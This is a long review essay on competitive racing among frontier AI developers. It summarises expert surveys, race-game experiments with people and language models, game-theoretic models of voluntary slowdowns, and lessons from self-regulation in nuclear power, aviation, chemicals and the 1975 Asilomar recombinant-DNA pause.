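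Many specialists consider the problem serious. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual, and a chance below 10% if they took pragmatic precautions. These estimates are opinions about a risk that nobody can yet measure, but they suggest that the experts thought the pressure could be reduced.

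### Race games with people and with language models

Researchers have used games to study how competition affects caution, because companies do not run controlled experiments on themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared the prize.

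Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned if they had played Unsafe. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The analysis covered 338 participants.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People did not play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The rules of the game may partly explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race at the 90% maximum, against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe shares the prize and ends with 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize and has a 90% chance of keeping it, which is worth about 99 units on average, although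 choosing Unsafe in every round would be ruinous.

The main findings come from later, exploratory analysis. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. When a player was level and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players also tended to play Unsafe more when they were behind, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence is weaker. That effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

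In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The researchers also changed how the prompt described the company's executive. In the models they tested this way, describing the executive as a risk-taker rather than as very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

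The researchers also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. In races with three, four and five players, the two OpenAI models they tested did not become steadily more reckless as the number of players grew. This result doesn't support Armstrong and colleagues' prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

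Experiments like these can show that a mechanism is possible. People with no stake in AI answered risky moves with risky moves of their own, which makes it more believable that managers would do the same. But the experiments cannot show how strong the effect is in real companies, which have lawyers, regulators and reputations. In the game, only the players could be harmed. Fernández Domingos and Han also varied only the risk and had no group that played without a rival, so their experiment did not measure how much competition itself reduces care. The results for language models are even weaker evidence about companies, since a change in the prompt could turn a cautious player into a reckless one.

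### When competition rewards care

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, he says, its rivals adopt it because job candidates, and sometimes customers and journalists, favour companies that have it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He has an interest in this account, because it justifies building frontier models to make them safer. But he also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", that a company raises others' standards most when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

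Other developers' actions provide some independent evidence of the effect. Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added filters much like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic counts these as successes. It found its filters and related safeguards affordable when it introduced them in May 2025. It is less hopeful about the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which a report from the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible".

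The examples suggest that a race to the top works best for measures that burden a company little compared with the credit they earn. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens costs little and barely slows a company down. A delay of several months hurts the company far more, and a better reputation among job candidates is unlikely to make up for it. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match it, but does not promise to delay its models in the meantime.

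Customers who pay for reliability also reward some kinds of care. A business that uses an AI agent to manage its accounts wants one that does not delete them, so a developer that tests for such failures should sell more. But the business gains nothing if the developer makes it harder for strangers to use the model to attack a hospital. Liability could partly correct this by making developers pay for harm to outsiders, whether or not their rivals are careful. That would work like the fine in the two-developer game. But victims would have to trace the harm to a particular developer, which is difficult when the damage is spread widely. In 2019, Askell and colleagues also found it unclear who would be liable when autonomous systems fail.

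Research on older industries is divided. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley found that American banks took more risks as competition reduced the value of their protected positions. Boyd and De Nicoló argued in 2005 that competition could also make banks safer, because it lowers the interest rates on loans and so gives borrowers less reason to take risks. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that American airlines with lower profits, especially smaller airlines, tended to have more accidents. Yet the industry's accident rate kept falling after Congress opened fares and routes to competition in 1978.

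Congress had left safety regulation in place when it deregulated fares, so airlines could undercut one another on price but could not legally skip required maintenance. Askell and colleagues give a similar explanation for the drug industry, where companies also gain a great deal by reaching the market first, but regulation, liability and customers together keep minimum safety standards at a level most people accept.

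## Could rival developers slow down without a binding rule?

Governments enforce safety rules on airlines and drug companies, but no such rule limits the speed of frontier training, so for now a slowdown would last only as long as each developer preferred to keep to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from January 2026 in which Hassabis was willing to advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 differ on whether developers could slow down without such an agreement, mostly because only one of them lets developers react to each other.

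### A race against a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that can change speed at any moment. Speed runs from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a year of racing adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises by g units a year whatever the developers do. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing developer's capability.

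There is no risk of disaster while the leading developer's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both developers face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate may jump as soon as the leader crosses the threshold, and it stays level or increases as the leader's capability rises further above it. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, and they ignore any other harm it causes.

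Until then, a developer with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α measures how much a developer's own progress raises its profit and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. Both developers discount future profit at a rate of r a year.

Under the racing strategy, a developer always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, if the two developers are level with each other and below the threshold, they race up to it and then move along it at speed g. If they are level and slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

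### The hazard at which pacing pays

Suppose both developers start level at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and they face no risk, so each developer's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) today. If they race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face a hazard. When that hazard is a constant λ, it works like an addition to the discount rate, and racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

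λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the pair gives up by pacing. With g = 0.5, α − β = 0.2 and r = 0.3 a year, the cutoff is a hazard of 0.1 a year, at which both strategies are worth 5. Racing is worth 6.7 at a hazard of 0.05 and 3.3 at a hazard of 0.2. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

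Developers may not pace even when both would profit from it. They will do so only if pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its strategy alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are two cutoffs, and that the lower one equals the cutoff for joint profit. The example in the table uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.1.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? | In the example |
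|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No | Below 0.10 a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes | 0.10 to 0.15 a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes | Above 0.15 a year |

The upper cutoff determines whether a developer would slow down against a rival that never does. A developer slightly ahead can keep the frontier safe for a while by slowing to speed g. This costs it (1 − g)α a year in profit growth, none of which it recovers while the rival keeps racing. When both slow down, each recovers (1 − g)β because its rival does less damage to its profits. The middle region is therefore wider when rivalry is harsher. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.3, the lower cutoff stays at 0.10 but the upper one rises to 0.25.

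In the middle region, the developers are in something like the stag hunt described earlier. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds the rival still racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A threat can sustain pacing here because each developer knows that if it speeds up, the other will race from then on.

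Below the lower cutoff, both developers earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so trust would not help, and they would not sign even an enforceable contract to slow down. In the example, a constant hazard of 0.05 a year is below the cutoff, yet it adds up to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. The developers accept that chance because they count only their own lost profits. As Fudenberg and Koh note, pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted the losses to society.

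The table covers strategies that depend only on the developers' current positions. A stronger theorem also covers strategies that depend on the whole history of the race. Under that theorem, two developers who start level at the threshold must race forever if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and they discount the future heavily enough. The developers in the example do not discount it that heavily, so the theorem does not rule out every arrangement slower than an all-out race, although permanent pacing remains impossible.

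Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient developers all favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the lower cutoff in the example falls from 0.10 to 0.02 a year. Developers that want to pace therefore have a commercial reason to support safety research that everyone can use.

Timing also matters, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Under the pacing strategy, two evenly matched developers in the example would be willing to wait about five months if the hazard were 0.12 a year, and about 19 months if it were 0.2. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing. A voluntary slowdown could therefore stop being worthwhile to the developers because they had put it off for too long.

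### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the setup so far, each developer sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, developers test and use models internally before releasing them, and until then rivals can only guess how good the models are. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag of L years between building a capability and deploying it, during which the other developer cannot observe it.

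A developer that secretly speeds up can race for L years before its rival notices. By then it leads by (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead if the rival responds by racing at the same speed. The longer the lag, the more a developer gains by cheating. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at any lag. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and never exceeds the upper one, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than some maximum.

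The maximum lag depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. At a constant hazard of 0.12 a year, the paper's formula gives about two years and five months when α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, but about eight months when α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. If the lag exceeds the maximum, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator. Such openness often raised the risk in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, but teams in that model could not respond to a rival that took less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can use what they learn about each other to retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation keeps both from cheating.

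The lag model assumes that an AI system creates no profit or risk until its developer deploys it. It therefore leaves out the chief fear about recursive self-improvement, which is that something will go wrong inside the company. If the danger began as soon as a developer built a system, a rival racing in secret would endanger both developers before either could react.

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper, models two developers that can never restart once they stop, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delays are too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, although there may also be equilibria in which both stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each developer is unsure whether its rival would ever stop under any circumstances. If each thinks the other very likely never would, both race to disaster. At intermediate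 levels of trust, they might stop at once or never. With enough trust, two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever.

In this model, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make stopping harder. A developer then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Once the news is fast enough, stopping first is worthwhile because the other will soon follow. In the paper's numerical example, this setback occurs only if each developer puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 12%, so better monitoring is safer for rivals that trust each other more than that.

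### Three developers and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimated how much faster developers race than they would under a limit that binds all of them. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on making models more capable during this period. Each also spends 5% of its compute on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

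A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the value of them all. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps the ordinary value of its business, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving first raises a developer's chance of winning the prize, from a third when all three are level to 55% when it has a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other.

Safety research produces knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous. Delay lowers the total risk if what developers learn in the extra time outweighs the added months of exposure to their existing models. Gan calls the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month", V.

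Consider one of N developers that speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. Its own research carries 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the extra hazard it causes is V/N. It gains r by receiving its money sooner, and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning. Here κ is how strongly a month's lead affects those odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The developer keeps speeding up until the gain and the hazard balance, at

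V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule delays all developers equally, so it takes the whole hazard into account and leaves each developer's odds unchanged. The rule that maximises their joint profit ends the delay at V = r. In Gan's calibration, with r at 0.25% a month, racing developers refuse an extra month of delay unless it cuts the total hazard by at least 0.083, which is 33 times the 0.0025 required under the common rule. The table shows the outcome of each arrangement.

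| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Race in which speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
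| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even a share of 0.06% leaves room for research, because compute doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, 0.06% of a developer's compute would be more than all the compute it had at the start. Modest cuts achieve little for the same reason. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff by only about four months.

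### Prize or shared hazard?

Racing developers move faster than the common rule would allow because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard it adds (the externality). How much of the extra risk Gan attributes to the competition depends on which of these two causes he removes first.

Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and the 6% under a common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the chance to 33%, and then removing the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed, including the chance of the prize, were three times as large.

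The contest accounts for less of the gap when racing is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%. The contest's importance also depends partly on an assumption, because Gan set κ so that developers would choose a 50% research share. The model therefore cannot show that real developers race mainly for the prize. If they do, removing the advantage of being first would slow them down more than making them pay for the harm they cause.

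### More developers, shared findings and restraint by one

Adding developers speeds up the race in Gan's model. Two developers devote 11% of their compute to capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five devote the maximum of 95% and face an 81% chance. Each newcomer is another rival that could win the prize, and each developer then takes into account a smaller share of the total hazard. These figures assume that a given amount of research carries the same total hazard however many developers do it. If each newcomer adds its own hazard instead, the share of compute devoted to capability research can fall as developers join, but total risk still rises as their number grows from one to five.

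*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the danger rises with the number of developers. In its model, companies divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources towards speed. Gan's model instead gives every newcomer its own compute. The result is more credible because it holds under both assumptions.

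Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which companies race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race. But with fewer companies, it can also lower the risk by letting them spend on safety, so a limit on compute could raise the risk in a concentrated market.

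One result in Gan's model favours openness. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would then bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so each would choose the same pace as under the common rule. The result requires complete and instant publication, because a delay gives the publisher a head start and anything it keeps private restores a reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

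Restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That fall is 27% of the reduction from a common rule. If the developer makes only a small cut, its rivals might not slow down at all. With three developers, the rivals slow down after a small cut only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a developer's business, and they speed up if it is worth less.

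UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the other model, in which rivals slow down when one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed. Gan's result suggests that this response depends on the size of the prize, which nobody knows. Either way, the commitment has to be credible, so a pledge that a developer can quietly abandon is not enough.

### Audits without a speed limit

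Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, whose voluntary controls and audits set no limit on speed. The Accord leaves N, r, κ and π unchanged, so each developer in the model still gains as much from going faster, and the race continues.

Audits could still lower the risk by making developers spend more on safety. If all three developers raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But they would also raise their capability share from 50% to 75%, because capability research would be less dangerous. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4.1%. Audits that made safety research more productive would have a similar effect, but faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

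Those shares add up to 100%, which leaves no compute for customers. Real developers could hardly afford to lose that revenue, given what they have borrowed and spent, but the model leaves out revenue during the takeoff. Gan therefore probably overstates how much developers would speed up in response to better safety.

Audits also cannot work by informing rivals in the model, because each developer chooses its research share once and never reacts to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an auditor that reported on internal capabilities could make pacing hold. The accord as it stands would not have this effect, because it does not require companies to publish their audit results. An audit scheme that showed each developer how fast the others were moving might slow the race even without a speed limit.

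### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% figure is an input to Gan's model that nobody estimated from data. It comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered the figure "for the sake of example", along with the 18-month takeoff, the three companies and a 40% risk under a strict safety regime. It said it was highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

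Gan fitted the model to these figures and listed where the fit fails. Outside the ranges in the table, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium.

| Input | Value used | No fit when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Below about 13 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Below about 11.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | Above about 49% |
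| Share of the hazard that comes from models already in use | 50% | Above about 79% |

The race can persist even when the model does not fit. With a takeoff of 9 or 12 months and κ held at its original value, developers race at the 95% maximum. Below an 11.8% chance of catastrophe, they would choose more than 50% even without a prize, so the contest no longer explains the race. The 11.8% threshold matters because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe. Those surveys did not ask about an all-out race, for which the figure should be higher, but many researchers might still give an estimate too low for Gan's split between contest and externality to apply.

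The most important assumption is that extra time leads to useful safety research. If developers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow them. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that the safety threshold rises steadily during a pause.

### Where the models agree

In all of these models, developers can end up racing although each would be better off if all went more slowly. This can happen even if no manager is reckless or badly informed. The models also leave out harm to the public beyond the developers' own losses, so the slower pace that developers would choose together may still be too fast for everyone else.

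The main disagreement is over whether a voluntary slowdown could last. Gan finds that a pledge to adopt the common pace would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. This result depends on the assumption that rivals cannot respond, and Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter it. Fudenberg and Koh show that a credible response can sustain a slowdown if the danger to the developers' own profits is high, each can see the other's internal progress soon enough, and capability is not too far ahead of safety. They prove this only for two developers, though at least three lead the real race.

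What a binding rule would need to do depends on developers' incentives and whether they can detect cheating in time. If each developer would slow down as long as the others did, the rule mainly has to convince each of them that the others will, and the slowdown might then continue even with light enforcement. If developers would rather all race than all slow down, or cannot detect cheating in time, the slowdown would last only as long as someone enforced it.

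## Did coordination on safety work in other dangerous industries?

Companies in several dangerous industries have tried to keep to common safety standards. American nuclear operators began inspecting one another after an accident that frightened all of them. Airlines shared reports of near misses, and chemical companies adopted a voluntary code. Biologists went further in the 1970s and stopped some of their own experiments.

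### Nuclear power and inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had given the plant B grades, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) cites research showing that electric utilities as a group lost market value after the accident. It also quotes the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, who realised that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) treats the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

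The operators also had a direct financial stake in one another's safety. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers.

The industry founded INPO in 1979, and every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor has belonged to it since. INPO describes its methods in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). About every two years, a team visits each plant, watches the operators handle simulated emergencies and compares the plant with standards that often exceed the legal minimum. The team scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the result to the company's chief executive. Between visits, INPO staff monitor performance data for signs of decline. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from companies in the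 industry, so the inspectors know the work well but are judging their peers.

A poor score in an INPO evaluation raises what a member pays for insurance. Members have instructed INPO to send its reports to their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Devanney, a blogger who is much more critical of the NRC than of INPO, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO can suspend the company's membership. If INPO learns of a breach of federal rules that the company has not reported, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

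In March 1987 the NRC, the federal regulator, shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, the industry's own safety organization, then sent the plant's owner a severe criticism of its senior management, and the company's chairman and president both left early in 1988.

INPO keeps its reports confidential because it believes plant staff would otherwise be less frank. Members may not use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage. But confidentiality also means the public cannot check the scores.

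Plant performance has improved. According to the Energy Information Administration, American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. INPO reports that radiation doses and industrial accident rates are now near record lows. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because all the operators joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers had also raised reactors' output. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

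INPO probably did little to keep new companies out. Its membership fell from 27 in an earlier edition of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* to 22 in the latest, but mergers can explain the drop, and a newcomer needs a licence from the NRC in any case. INPO also helps new plants start up, including recent ones in China and the United Arab Emirates. However, few companies tried to build reactors in the United States in those decades, so INPO had little opportunity to affect entry.

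### Airlines and shared near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early because its crew misunderstood an instruction. It hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

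The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began collecting confidential reports of safety incidents in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since sent in more than two million reports. Researchers can use the reports to find hazards but not to calculate how common those hazards are, because people choose what to report.

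The Commercial Aviation Safety Team had a more ambitious aim. After two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. Airlines, aircraft makers, unions and government agencies formed the team soon afterwards. Its members study past accidents, estimate how many each possible remedy would have prevented, and agree to adopt the most promising remedies. Airlines also give flight data to MITRE, a non-profit that combines the records so that no airline can see a rival's.

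The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and their effects are hard to separate. One of the most valuable remedies was a device that warns pilots of rising ground ahead, and the FAA made it compulsory in 2000. Flying also became safer in the rest of the world. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated in *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* (2020) that the worldwide risk was one death per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997, one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017. The American programme may have sped up this improvement, but much of it would probably have happened anyway.

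Sharing data helps only if somebody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found records showing that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in a little over three years.

The safety team does not decide who may run an airline, and new airlines kept entering the market, such as JetBlue, which began flying in 2000. A new airline needs a certificate from the FAA, but it can use the safety lessons that older airlines learned.

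### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

The code contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

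King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care code worked. It compared members' toxic chemical releases, which federal law had required factories to report since 1987, with those of non-members. The study covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

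King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. They averaged these differences across a company's facilities to get its score, and used the yearly change in the score to tell whether the company was improving compared with similar companies.

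Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, in a dirtier branch of the industry, or more polluting than others in their branch. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could easily have presented as a success of its code.

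A code without penalties attracts poor performers because they have the most to gain from looking like everyone else. Suppose membership costs 1 in fees and paperwork, and the good name it brings is worth 3 to a dirty company but only 0.5 to a clean one, which already has a good name. Only the dirty company joins, a problem economists call adverse selection. Now suppose the association checks its members and expels those that do not clean up. Cleaning up would cost the dirty company another 4, so it no longer gains by joining, and membership becomes worth more to the clean company because outsiders have a reason to trust members. A second problem, moral hazard, arises after a company has joined. If membership protects the company from criticism and nobody checks its work, it has less reason to make an effort.

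Adverse selection in Responsible Care was limited. Large companies such as DuPont had reason to join because the industry's reputation mattered so much to them, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later questioned the method. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their study, pointed out that few plants changed status during the period and that the data on plants' output were unreliable. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins, they used factors that should influence a company's decision to join but not pollution at the plant in question, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. They found that membership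 raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion harms the company's own staff and equipment and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

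Barnett and King found that Responsible Care also protected the chemical industry's share prices. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of the programme, the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The fading memory of Bhopal did not explain the change. Once the programme existed, accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry, and non-members benefited as much as members did.

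Together, these studies suggest that investors worried less about the industry even though its members polluted no less than they otherwise would have. King and Lenox noted that this could happen because a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image, whereas fishermen who agree to limits must protect the fish. Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

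The industry later made the programme stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Members may already have been doing what they could to prevent accidents. Auditors may also have mostly checked whether a company had the right procedures, which it can have without being any safer.

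Responsible Care did not keep nonmembers out of the market. About nine in ten chemical companies in King and Lenox's data never joined, and they continued to sell chemicals.

### Biologists who paused their own research

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow the resulting recombinant DNA in bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. They asked for caution with a third kind and proposed no limits on other biological research.

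The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants.

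Researchers appear to have kept to the pause, although nobody could enforce it. It was short and narrow, and the people who asked for it were among those with the most to lose by waiting. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public money. The danger also appears to have been smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. Asilomar therefore shows that researchers can stop together, but gives little evidence about whether stopping prevented a disaster.

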